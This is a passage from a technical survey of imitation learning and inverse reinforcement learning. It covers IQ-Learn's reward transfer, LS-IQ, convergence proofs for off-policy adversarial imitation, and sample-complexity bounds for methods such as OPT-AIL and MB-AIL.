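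Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents straightforward transfer. A short calculation shows how severe the problem is. IQ-Learn assigns each transition the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′). If a new agent trains on this reward under different dynamics, its own Q-function, Q̂, must satisfy

Q̂(s,a) = E_new[Q(s,a) − γV(s′) + γV̂(s′)]

Setting Q̂ = Q solves this equation under any dynamics, because the two value terms cancel. The new agent therefore repeats the old policy everywhere, even if IQ-Learn has found the courier's true Q-function. After the landslide, taking the closed north road leads straight to the end state and earns 1.8 − 0 = 1.8, while the southern trip earns a total of 0.9, so the courier still goes north 71% of the time.

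One could instead average the reward over next states in the original environment and store the result for each state and action. With the true Q-function, this would give the true reward. But the expert's choices determine only the differences between Q-values within a state, so the penalty, which favours rewards that are small on the expert's data, sets their overall level. As c approaches zero, the courier's learned reward approaches 0.14 each for taking the north road and delivering there, and −0.34 for each of the two southern steps. An agent trained on these values takes the closed road 68% of the time, compared with 29% under the true reward.

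IQ-Learn has a state-only version, which replaces the expert's actions in the objective with actions from the learner's policy. In a point maze, the reward it recovered was high on every side of the goal, as it should be if it depends only on location. Garg and colleagues tested generalization to new starting positions and goals but not to new dynamics, so their results do not show whether this reward transfers as AIRL's state-only reward did.

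### A bounded penalty and fixed targets

IQ-Learn's reward has no lower bound. If the learner takes an action 50 times as often as the expert, the formula with c = 0.5 gives a reward of 1 − 50 = −49, and the reward for an action the expert never takes can fall without limit. Garg and colleagues derived their penalty for expert data only, but found that this made continuous control unstable, so in practice they penalized the learner's data as well. Their derivation does not cover that change, because exp(Q − V) is no longer exactly the best response to Q when the penalty depends on the policy.

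Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what the modified penalty does. With equal weight on both data sets, the best reward becomes

r = (1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c, so the action whose reward was −49 now has a reward of −1.9. For a fixed policy, maximizing the objective is equivalent to fitting the implied reward by least squares, with a target of 1/c on the expert's data and −1/c on the learner's.

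Known bounds on the reward also bound the Q-values, so LS-IQ can clip the learner's training targets, which may otherwise grow uncontrollably as the network learns from its own estimates. It uses a fixed target for the expert's actions, and an additional critic for the entropy and penalty terms restores the correct policy update. LS-IQ also corrects the assumption that absorbing states have zero reward. Al-Hafez and colleagues report more stable training and better scores than earlier methods, especially where episodes can end early. Later theory gives finite-sample guarantees for quadratic reward penalties.

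LS-IQ's bounded reward equals (2D − 1)/c, where D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) is GAIL's optimal discriminator. This reward is zero everywhere when the learner matches the expert, so LS-IQ improves stability without explaining the expert's aims any better.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) avoid the min-max problem more simply in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*. They train a classifier once, before the policy, to distinguish the expert's actions from random actions in the same states. The classifier then sorts each state-action pair into one of two buffers as the learner collects it. Pairs that look like the expert's get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and an off-policy algorithm trains a deterministic policy on both buffers. The derivation assumes that the expert is also deterministic.

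Sun and colleagues report better sample efficiency than several off-policy adversarial methods. Freezing the classifier gives the Q-function a fixed reward to learn from, but it also means the classifier's mistakes cannot be corrected as the learner reaches new states. The reward measures resemblance to the expert, so it would not transfer to new dynamics.

### Two tests from 2026

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well learned rewards generalize to states missing from the demonstrations. They simulated a recommendation service whose users tire of repeated topics. Each user has a different reward, and the learner sees only recorded behaviour. Their method, LowRank, assumes that a few shared patterns explain all users' choice probabilities, so one user's data can fill gaps in another's.

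After learning the rewards, they offered each user less and less of their favourite genre and computed new policies using the exact new dynamics. IQ-Learn was competitive before the change, but its normalized return then fell by 17.1 points for every additional 10 percentage points of the new policy's visits that lay outside that user's recorded states. LowRank's return stayed flat, with an estimated change of +2.6 points (95% interval −3.2 to 8.3).

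GenPQR, which estimates each user's policy by classification and then computes the reward by regression, fell by 17.6 points, almost as much as IQ-Learn. The drop therefore does not point to a flaw specific to IQ-Learn. LowRank obtains its rewards in much the same way as GenPQR, so the difference between their results mainly reflects the sharing of information across users. Treating all users as one did not help, because it ignored their different preferences.

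In another experiment, Tran and colleagues deleted the observations most informative about one shared pattern, and errors grew along that pattern. Deleting the same number of other observations did much less damage, so the smaller dataset alone did not explain the errors. However, the simulated rewards had only four preference dimensions, which suits a method that looks for a few shared patterns. IQ-Learn had no access to the environment, and the comparison excluded interactive adversarial methods such as AIRL.

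Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use the same link between Q and the reward but stop alternating between reward and policy. Their method first trains a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise, and then works in three stages:

1. The diffusion policy shows how to change an action to make it more expert-like. In the soft model, this direction is also the direction in which Q rises. The method fits Q to these directions and then fits V to Q.
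2. The directions leave an unknown offset in each state, which is the shaping ambiguity again. The method chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give absorbing states a value of zero.
3. A reward network learns Q(s,a) − γV(s′) from recorded transitions.

The next table gives correlations with the true reward, averaged over six tasks, and training times on a small maze and on a pen-turning task for a robot hand.

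| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Maze, hours | Pen, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 4.83 |
| ValueDICE | 0.64 | 0.71 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.88 | 14.88 |

Shaping can lower these correlations because they compare rewards for individual state-action pairs, whereas IQ-Learn's 0.99 correlation compares episode totals. A lower correlation therefore need not mean worse behaviour in the original environment. Chen and colleagues trained new agents on the learned rewards for the maze and kitchen tasks but tested them only in the original environments, so their results don't show whether the rewards transfer to new dynamics.

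Removing the offsets made results worse on every task tested, which is good evidence that the second stage helps. The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret because loop-free IRL changes both the training sequence and the type of policy that supplies the learning signal. A version that kept the diffusion policy but alternated between updating the reward and the policy would help separate their effects. Removing the adversary also does not guarantee faster training, since IQ-Learn took about five times as long as AIRL on the maze and three times as long on the pen task.

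## A convergence proof for imitation from old data

DAC trains its discriminator on the whole replay buffer without the importance weights that would correct for old data. This worked in experiments, but for six years nobody proved that such training converges. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for a simplified algorithm that reuses only recent data. The proof's significance depends on what "converges" means, which varies from paper to paper.

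### Stationary points, optima and regret

The weakest result is convergence to a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters helps either the policy or the adversary. The policy at such a point can be far from the expert's. Suppose a policy chooses between the courier's two roads using a softmax over two adjustable scores. The gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going north. So a courier who goes north once in a thousand trips is almost at a stationary point whatever the reward, although the expert goes north 71% of the time.

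Convergence to the global optimum is a much stronger guarantee. The optimum is the policy with the smallest imitation gap under the worst reward in the class. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, that gap is zero.

Regret measures the whole course of training instead of its end. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, define it for imitation as

Regret(K) = max over r: Σₖ [J(π_E, r) − J(πₖ, r)]

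where J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, and πₖ is the learner's policy in iteration k of K. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average regret per iteration goes to zero. *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* (2024) describes averaging as the classic way to turn such a bound into a guarantee for one solution. In imitation, the averaged solution is an agent that, like AILBoost's, picks one of its K past policies at random for each episode. Its worst-case imitation gap equals the average regret.

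This guarantee does not extend to the last policy. A courier who alternated between going north 50% and 92% of the time would have zero average regret even though neither policy matches the expert, because the two errors cancel under every reward.

### Proofs that use the current policy

Five earlier papers prove convergence for algorithms whose reward update compares the expert with the current policy. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) covered linear quadratic regulators, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and costs are quadratic. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) allowed general dynamics but proved convergence only to stationary points. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues,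 2020) and *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) then proved global convergence. In the table, T and K count policy updates and ε is the target error.

| Work | What converges | Main assumptions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | policy and cost, to a unique saddle point | linear dynamics, quadratic cost, stable starting policy | about 1/ε updates, and geometric near the end |
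| Chen, Wang and colleagues | policy and reward, to a stationary point | reward linear in fixed features, fast-mixing dynamics | about 1/ε updates |
| Zhang, Cai and colleagues | a mixture of all policies, to the global optimum | very wide two-layer networks, a learner that keeps covering the expert's states | error falls as 1/√T |
| Guan and colleagues | policy, to the global optimum | finite states and actions, a reward problem with a single well-defined peak | 1/√T, or 1/T for regularized TRPO |
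| Shani and colleagues | average regret, to zero | finite states and actions, exploration bonuses | 1/√K, plus an error from limited demonstrations |

Some of these assumptions are far from practice. The network width that Zhang, Cai and colleagues need grows as T⁶, so 100 updates would require about a trillion neurons, ignoring constants. Guan and colleagues run an inner loop of reward updates before each policy step, whereas GAIL alternates single updates to the reward and the policy. They also need a regularizer on the reward, and a gap as large as the regularizer's maximum value can remain after convergence.

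For linear systems, Cai and colleagues show that the saddle point reproduces the expert's policy when there is no regularizer, but their convergence proof requires one. They describe the result as recovering the optimal policy and reward, but also note that several cost functions can make the same expert optimal, and they aim to find any one of them.

### Splitting the regret

The proof for old data builds on a decomposition by Shani and colleagues. Write L(π, r) for J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), the learner's shortfall under reward r, and let rₖ be the reward in iteration k. For any fixed reward r,

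L(πₖ, r) = L(πₖ, rₖ) + [L(πₖ, r) − L(πₖ, rₖ)]

The first term on the right is the learner's shortfall on the reward it was actually trained on. Summed over training, it can't exceed the policy regret, which compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole sequence of rewards, because the expert's policy is one of the candidates. The bracket is the adversary's regret for having used rₖ instead of r. Therefore

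Regret(K) ≤ policy regret + reward regret

and it is enough to show that each part grows more slowly than K.

The algorithm of Chen, Giammarino and colleagues works on episodes of H steps, without discounting, and stores the reward as a table of numbers between 0 and 1. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for B episodes.
2. Raise the reward of the state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the last N policies did, lower it for the others, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
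3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting recorded transitions. Add a bonus to rarely tried actions, and compute the action values Q̂ backwards from the end of the episode.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(σQ̂(s,a)), then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

The last step is mirror descent, which improves the current objective while penalizing distance from the previous solution. For such policy updates, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an average regret proportional to √(log A / K), where A is the number of actions. That bound takes the action values as given, but here the learner must also discover the dynamics, so it needs the bonuses.

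An imitator with few demonstrations must explore to learn how to get back from states they don't cover, whereas with unlimited demonstrations it could simply clone the expert. Shani and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without exploration bonuses on a small finite problem, averaging over 400 seeds, and regret was consistently lower with the bonuses.

### Why recent data does little harm

Old data enters in the second step. With fresh data, the reward update would try to maximize J(π_E, r) − J(πₖ₋₁, r). Reuse replaces the current policy's return by an average over N policies:

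J(π_E, r) − (1/N) Σₙ J(πₖ₋ₙ, r), with n from 1 to N

If the policies in the average are nearly the same, so are the two objectives. The proof makes this precise as follows.

1. Since Q̂ lies between 0 and H, one policy update changes the log-odds between any two actions by at most σH. The theorem sets σ = √(2 log A / (H²K)), which makes this limit √(2 log A / K).
2. Policies that choose similar actions visit similar states. The difference in occupancy at a given step is at most the sum of the policy differences up to that step, so it grows with the length of the episode.
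3. On average, the stored policies are (N − 1)/2 updates behind the current one. The mismatch is therefore of order N/√K.
4. The mismatch goes to zero if N grows more slowly than √K, which mathematicians write as N = o(√K).

No importance weights are used, because the small steps keep the error small without them. The problem in the DAC courier example was different, because half of the buffer's data came from one old policy and was never removed.

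The courier's fork, with its two roads and two-step episodes, shows why √K is the threshold. The next table gives, in percentage points, the most that one update can change the probability of going north and the largest possible gap between the current policy and the average of the stored policies.

| Iterations K | Largest change per update | N = K^0.4 | Gap with N = K^0.4 | Gap with N = √K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
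| 10,000 | 0.29 | 40 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.029 | 251 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0029 | 1,585 | 2.3 | 14.7 |

When N equals √K, longer training doesn't reduce the possible gap. If N grows as K raised to any power below 0.5, the possible gap shrinks, but this can be very slow. For example, when N equals K^0.4, the possible gap is proportional to K^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many iterations. With a fixed N, it shrinks much faster, as 1/√K.

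The condition o(√K) describes growth as K increases, so it sets no exact limit for a single run. For 10,000 iterations, we can say only that 40 policies cause less mismatch than 100 would. The constants also matter, and the published bound allows a change of 2.4 points per update at the fork, eight times the true maximum.

Steps this small can still bring the learner's policy to the expert's. Over 10,000 iterations, they can change the log-odds by a total of 118, and raising the probability of going north from 50% to 71% requires a change of only 0.9.

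### What the theorem promises

The main theorem states that, for S states, A actions and a fixed N, the regret is with high probability at most on the order of the sum of four terms, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Source of regret | Size |
|---|---|
| Policy updates | √(H⁴S²AK) |
| Reward updates | √(H²SAK) |
| Mismatch from old policies | √(H⁴A²(N − 1)²K) |
| Sampling error in the learner's occupancy | √(H³SAK/(BN)) |

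Every term grows as √K, so the average regret falls as 1/√K. Doubling the episode length quadruples the first and third terms. Doubling the number of states doubles the first term and doesn't change the mismatch.

Reuse raises the third term and lowers the fourth. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues find that the sum of these two terms is smallest when N is proportional to (S/(HAB))^(1/3). They conclude that reuse is worthwhile in problems with many states, where the gain from more data outweighs the mismatch. An on-policy learner would need to collect N times as many trajectories per iteration to reach the same sampling error.

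The theorem supports convergence better than it supports this saving. The policy term is √(HSBN) times as large as the sampling term. In a room of 81 cells with 27-step episodes, that is a factor of 47 even when B and N are both 1. Reducing the sampling term therefore barely changes the total bound.

The division by N is also doubtful. Each trajectory takes part in N successive reward updates with a weight of 1/N, so for any fixed reward, its sampling error counts once in full over the whole run, as it would without reuse. The proof applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality as though each update had its own independent errors, but successive updates share most of their data. Convergence still holds under moderate reuse, because the reward table changes so little between updates that the extra dependence stays small for N = o(√K). The argument doesn't show that reuse saves environment steps,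 so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Rooms and simulated robots

The first experiments used empty grid rooms in MiniGrid, a library of simple navigation tasks. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It can move in four directions or stay put. Episodes in an n × n room have 3n steps. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues supplied four handmade demonstrations, trained for 10,000 environment steps and repeated each run with five seeds.

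With N = 32, the agent matched the expert after about 1,000 steps in each of the 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 rooms. With only the current policy's data, it needed all 10,000 steps in the smallest room and had not matched the expert by then in the other two. Reusing four policies helped less as the rooms grew, and reusing more than 32 brought little further benefit.

They take this as consistent with their formula for the best N, but only the direction fits, not the sizes. In these rooms S/(HA) equals n/15, so without its unknown constant the formula gives a best N below 1 in all three. It also predicts that the best N grows by only 44% from the smallest room to the largest.

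These runs depart from the theorem in two ways. The policy steps were about nine times as large as the theorem prescribes, and the agent knew the transition probabilities, so its step counts leave out the steps needed to learn the dynamics. An agent with that knowledge could calculate its current occupancy exactly without taking any steps. Shani and colleagues do much the same with an estimated model, which lets old transitions inform the reward update without any mismatch between policies. The runs are therefore best treated as a stand-in for problems with no usable model.

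The second set of experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with ten demonstrations from an SAC expert, 100,000 environment steps and ten seeds. Neural networks replaced the tables, and GAIL's discriminator replaced the reward update. Every N above 1 did better than N = 1 on every robot, but very large values added little over small ones, and the best value followed no clear pattern across robots.

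This comparison is cleaner than the original one between DAC and GAIL because all versions trained the policy off-policy in the same way and differed only in the discriminator's data. The results therefore show that old data helps the discriminator, apart from the benefit of an off-policy policy optimizer. Orsini and colleagues had also found large discriminator buffers preferable in their much broader study.

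### The distance to DAC and SAC

| | The theorem | DAC and SAC-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| States | finitely many, or dynamics and rewards linear in known features | usually continuous |
| Reward | a table with values between 0 and 1 | a neural network |
| Policy update | exact reweighting that stays close to the previous policy | gradient steps, with no such limit |
| Dynamics | estimated by counting, with exploration bonuses | no model, and exploration through random actions |
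| Data for the reward | the last N policies, with N = o(√K) | often the whole replay buffer |
| Demonstrations | unlimited in the main analysis | often a handful |

Unlimited demonstrations are the least troubling of these assumptions, because a limited number adds a statistical error unrelated to reusing the learner's own data. The linear version of the theorem replaces the number of states with the number of features, which must be known in advance.

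The buffer is a bigger difference. A million steps of DAC on a task with 1,000-step episodes amount to 1,000 rounds of collecting data. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, while the buffer holds data from all 1,000 rounds. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues report that keeping all the data works in practice, but they can't prove that it converges and think a proof would need a sharper analysis. They also weight all stored policies equally, and suspect that a better weighting would improve the result.

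The policy update may matter even more, because the proof depends on consecutive policies being close. SAC moves its policy towards exp(Q/α), whatever the previous policy was. If the discriminator changes abruptly, that target changes with it. Low learning rates and slowly changing target networks usually make the policy change more slowly, but they don't provide the bound the proof requires. With DAC's 1,000 policy updates per episode, even neighbouring episodes may come from quite different policies.

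Some practical algorithms come closer. Shani and colleagues note that TRPO, GAIL's original optimizer, is itself a form of mirror descent. Mirror descent policy optimization (MDPO), which Chen, Giammarino and colleagues used for the robots, approximates the same step with a neural network and can learn from a replay buffer. In Shani and colleagues' experiments with ten demonstrations, both GAIL and their own method did significantly better with off-policy MDPO than with TRPO. To get DAC's sample efficiency and some of the theorem's theoretical support, one could combine MDPO with a discriminator buffer that drops old policies, though no proof covers the neural version.

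### A small gap does not identify the reward

The theorem bounds the imitation gap for the worst reward in the class, which includes the true reward if that also lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't show that rₖ approaches the true reward. A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the policies are alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that when the reward class is too simple, two quite different policies can earn nearly the same return under every reward in it. A richer class distinguishes policies better but needs more demonstrations to generalize.

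In the courier's case, the algorithm can't converge to the true reward. Its policy update has no entropy bonus, so under rewards of 2 and 1, or the same rewards scaled down to fit the table, the learner would keep shifting until it always went north. It can stay at the expert's 71% only under a reward that makes both roads equally good. Like GAIL's reward at convergence, such a reward would be useless for training a new courier.

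## Bounds on demonstrations and interactions, from OPT-AIL to dually regularized imitation

A regret bound describes how an algorithm's errors add up during training. Sample-complexity bounds are more useful for planning an experiment because they give the number of demonstrations to record and episodes to run. Since 2024, these bounds have covered adversarial methods with general function classes, not only finite tables and linear models. Some of the algorithms also run on simulated robots, though the implementations always differ somewhat from the versions analyzed in the proofs.

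### Reading a sample-complexity bound

A sample-complexity bound gives an amount of data that is enough to bring the imitation gap below a chosen precision ε with high probability. Let N be the number of expert trajectories (in the proof for old data, N was the number of stored policies), K the number of episodes the learner runs, and H the number of steps in an episode. The learner then takes KH environment steps in total.

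One can read these numbers off a regret bound. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, studied problems whose dynamics and rewards are linear in d known features. Their algorithm's regret is at most of order

H²d^(3/2)√K + KH^(3/2)d/√N

Dividing by K gives an average regret of H²d^(3/2)/√K + H^(3/2)d/√N. To reduce both terms to ε, the learner needs about H⁴d³/ε² episodes and H³d²/ε² demonstrations. The second term doesn't contain K, so in this bound more episodes can't make up for too few demonstrations.

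The power of ε determines what extra precision costs. Suppose 100 trajectories are enough for a gap of 10% of the maximum return.

| Target gap | Trajectories if N grows as 1/ε | Trajectories if N grows as 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 200 | 400 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Halving ε doubles the cost in one case and quadruples it in the other.

The power of H is harder to compare between papers because it depends on how they scale rewards. Some allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so the maximum return is H, and a gap of 10 in a 1,000-step episode is 1% of the maximum. Others scale rewards so that the maximum return is 1. Replacing ε by Hε converts a bound from the first scale to the second, which removes two factors of H from any term proportional to 1/ε². The bounds below use a maximum return of 1 unless stated otherwise. They omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they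 show how the number of demonstrations or interactions grows but can't predict how many a particular run will need.

### What cloning achieves without interaction

Behaviour cloning sets the standard for these bounds because it needs no episodes at all. Theorists long thought that its errors must compound, with the number of demonstrations growing as H² when each step can earn up to 1. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximizes the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded actions. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class Π of candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ

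gap ≤ 8 log(2|Π|/δ) / N

For 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 850 trajectories guarantee a gap of 10%, and about 1,700 guarantee 5%. The episode length doesn't appear. The argument has four steps:

1. Maximizing the probability of the recorded actions also fits the distribution of whole trajectories. The squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the learner's trajectory distribution is from the expert's, falls as log|Π|/N whatever the length of the trajectories.
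2. Let p be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. Until they first disagree they visit the same states, so p is the same whichever of them is in control.
3. An episode without disagreement costs nothing, and any other episode costs at most the maximum return. The gap is therefore at most p.
4. For a deterministic expert, p is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.

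Older analyses counted the learner's mistakes in states the expert visits, then multiplied by H because the learner might drift to other states. The second step makes that multiplication unnecessary.

The argument fails when the expert is stochastic, because even two copies of the same expert can choose different actions. In this case, Foster and colleagues get a gap of order √(σ² log|Π| / N) plus a smaller term, where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. The number of demonstrations needed to reach a gap of ε therefore grows as 1/ε².

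The courier example shows where both rates come from. Estimating the expert's 71% from N recorded trips leaves a typical error of 0.45/√N, and each unit of error changes the return by 0.9. Reaching a typical error of 0.01 in the return therefore takes about 1,700 trips, and 0.005 takes about 6,700. One trip is enough to learn a deterministic courier's choice at the fork, so the remaining risk is a situation that no recording contains. If roadworks appear with probability p and a clone that has never seen them loses 1, the expected loss is p(1 − p)^N. This is largest when p is about 1/N, where it equals 0.0037 for 100 trips and 0.0018 for 200.

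Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat these rates for every problem, even in small examples with two candidate policies. Their lower bounds apply to learners that can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in any state they reach, so they also apply to adversarial imitation, which can't query the expert.

In practice, the policy class has to contain the expert, and it has to share parameters between time steps, as almost all neural policies do. If every time step has a separate policy, log|Π| grows with H and the H² dependence comes back. In the paper's experiments, with returns scaled to a fixed maximum, the gap did not grow with episode length on Walker2d or the Atari game BeamRider. It grew on a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

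### When interaction can still help

A worst-case lower bound doesn't prevent a method from doing better on other problems. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked why adversarial methods can nearly match an expert over 1,000 steps from a single demonstration. Standard analyses bound the gap between expert and learner at order min(H, H√(|S|/N)) for H steps, |S| states, N demonstrations and a reward of at most 1 per step. With one demonstration and many states, this bound is of order H, the most the learner could lose, so it doesn't explain the near match.

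They studied TV-AIL, which minimizes the total variation distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the learner's and the expert's occupancies. Their problems resemble walking: a wrong action can send the agent to a bad state that it never leaves, where it earns nothing. There the gap is at most of order

min(1, √(|S|/N))

For a 1,000-step task, this means losing about one step's reward out of 1,000.

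The reason is that, at every step except the last, the learner can use the expert's later states to choose an action. Suppose a walking robot reaches a posture that isn't in the recordings. Cloning has no expert action to copy there, but the recordings show the expert upright a moment later. A learner trained to match those later states has to choose the action that keeps the robot upright.

This advantage disappears when actions don't affect the next state. If every state leads only to itself, later steps carry no information about earlier ones, and the task splits into H separate imitation problems. Xu and colleagues prove that TV-AIL's worst-case gap then grows in proportion to H. Their analysis assumes a deterministic expert and doesn't bound the number of episodes needed to find the best policy.

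Adversarial imitation can also need fewer demonstrations than cloning when the reward is simple. In a city with 10,000 junctions where only two depots earn anything, a clone has to learn what to do at every junction, while an adversarial learner has only two unknown rewards and can find the routes by driving around. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* expresses this by replacing log|Π| with log|R|, where R is the class of candidate rewards. With only one candidate, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

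The paper has only weak evidence that rewards are simpler than policies. On Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705. But a policy may need a large network to make optimization work, which has little to do with how many demonstrations it needs. In a grid-world test, online imitation also improved when neighbouring cells had to share a reward, but the agent used Q-learning with a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's state-action pairs, so it had no adversary.

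Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random. It only has to learn which action goes with which state, so its sample complexity stays at 1/ε. Adversarial methods match occupancies, so if the courier skidded on three of the four recorded trips through unusually bad luck, the adversary treats skidding as expert-like. The sample complexity bound for the paper's own method, MB-AIL, scales as 1/ε² in this setting.

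### OPT-AIL: optimism with general function classes

Earlier bounds for limited demonstrations and unknown dynamics covered only finite tables or linear features, and their algorithms used exploration bonuses that are hard to compute for neural networks. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed both restrictions with optimization-based adversarial imitation learning (OPT-AIL). Like the regret proof for old data, its proof splits the gap into a reward error and a policy error, and each iteration reduces them in turn.

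OPT-AIL can learn the reward with any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The practical version uses follow-the-regularized-leader, which picks the reward that best separates the expert from all earlier policies combined, with a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in the reward. Training against all earlier policies means training on the whole replay buffer. DAC did this without a proof, and Chen, Giammarino and colleagues could justify it only for recent data.

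The whole buffer is the right comparison here because the theorem's guarantee is for a random mixture of all K past policies, and the buffer contains that mixture's average behaviour. The mixture can match the expert even if no single policy does, as with the courier who alternated between 50% and 92%.

For the policy, OPT-AIL fits a Q-function to all stored transitions by minimizing

BE(Q) − λ maxₐ Q₁(s₁,a)

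where s₁ is the starting state and Q₁ its value at the first step. BE is the squared Bellman error, the mismatch between Q(s,a) and the reward plus the best value of the next state, minus the part that even the best-fitting function would leave. The second term makes the agent optimistic. Among Q-functions that fit the data about equally well, it prefers one that promises a high return. If the courier has never tried a third road, the data can't rule out that it is excellent, so the agent drives down it, and the new transitions either confirm the promise or correct it.

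The guarantee needs four assumptions:

- The reward class contains the true reward.
- The Q-class contains the optimal Q-function for every reward in the class.
- Applying a Bellman update to any function in the Q-class gives another function in it.
- The generalized eluder coefficient, d, is small. It limits how often a Q-function can fit all past data and still be badly wrong about the next policy.

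Under these assumptions, about log|R|/ε² demonstrations and H²d log(|Q||R|)/ε² episodes are enough for an error of at most ε plus any error left by imperfect optimization. For infinite classes, |R| and |Q| stand for covering numbers, the number of functions needed to closely approximate every member of the class.

These figures are far from what experiments use. With 1,000-step episodes and a 10% gap, H²/ε² alone comes to 100 million episodes. Xu and colleagues' experiments took 500,000 steps, or 500 such episodes. They used eight DeepMind Control tasks, with five seeds and one to ten demonstrations. OPT-AIL matched or beat IQ-Learn and four other methods on every task. With one demonstration, only OPT-AIL came close to the expert on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

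The code replaces each of the two optimization problems with a single gradient step. It trains an actor and a target network, adds a gradient penalty to the reward, and uses one policy instead of a mixture. It keeps the optimism term, but nothing ensures that the neural networks solve either problem well, so the experiments support the design more than they test the theorem.

### MB-AIL: a learned model and variance-dependent bounds

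OPT-AIL never learns how the environment works. MB-AIL, from 2025, does. Its theoretical version repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and store the transitions.
2. Update the reward with a no-regret algorithm, as in OPT-AIL.
3. Keep every candidate model of the dynamics whose likelihood on the stored transitions is close to the best.
4. Choose the policy and the surviving model that together promise the highest return under the current reward.

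The last step is optimistic in the same way as OPT-AIL, but the uncertainty now concerns the dynamics. The bound on demonstrations is of order

N = σ_E² log|R| / ε² + log|R| / ε

where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, taken for the reward in the class that makes it largest. Theorists call such bounds "second-order" because they depend on a variance. If the expert's return has a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum, σ_E² is 0.01, and the second term is the larger one until the target gap falls below 1%. Up to that point, halving the gap costs closer to twice as many demonstrations than four times as many.

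The number of episodes has a similar bound, of order σ²(d log|P| + log|R|)/ε² plus lower-order terms, where P is the class of models, d here measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and σ² is the largest return variance of any policy the algorithm might consider. Neither bound grows with H except through logarithms. In a deterministic environment σ² is zero, but the online reward updates still contribute a 1/ε² term without the complexity factors.

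MB-AIL's paper also proves lower bounds for both costs. On a specially built family of problems, any algorithm needs at least about σ_E²/ε² demonstrations and

K = σ² (log|P|)² e^(−N) / ε²

episodes. The first agrees with Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts and leaves a gap of log|R| to what MB-AIL achieves. The second is new, since earlier lower bounds for general classes counted only demonstrations.

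The factor e^(−N) severely limits the lower bound, though. With one demonstration it is 0.37, with ten it is 0.00005, and with 64 it is about 10⁻²⁸. It makes sense that the requirement falls, because enough demonstrations reveal the right actions without any interaction. But *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* tests MB-AIL with 64 demonstrations, where the lower bound requires essentially no interaction. Its claim of optimal interaction therefore applies to learners with very few demonstrations, not to its own experiments.

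### MB-AIL on simulated robots

The experiments used three MuJoCo robots and three seeds. The table gives average returns and then the approximate number of environment steps reported for the two newer methods.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,609 | 4,637 | 5,885 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,857 | 2,697 | 343 |
| GAIL | 3,212 | 3,777 | 1,614 |
| OPT-AIL | 3,439 | 4,238 | 2,014 |
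| MB-AIL | 3,451 | 4,170 | 5,816 |
| Steps, OPT-AIL | 210,000 | 320,000 | 220,000 |
| Steps, MB-AIL | 60,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |

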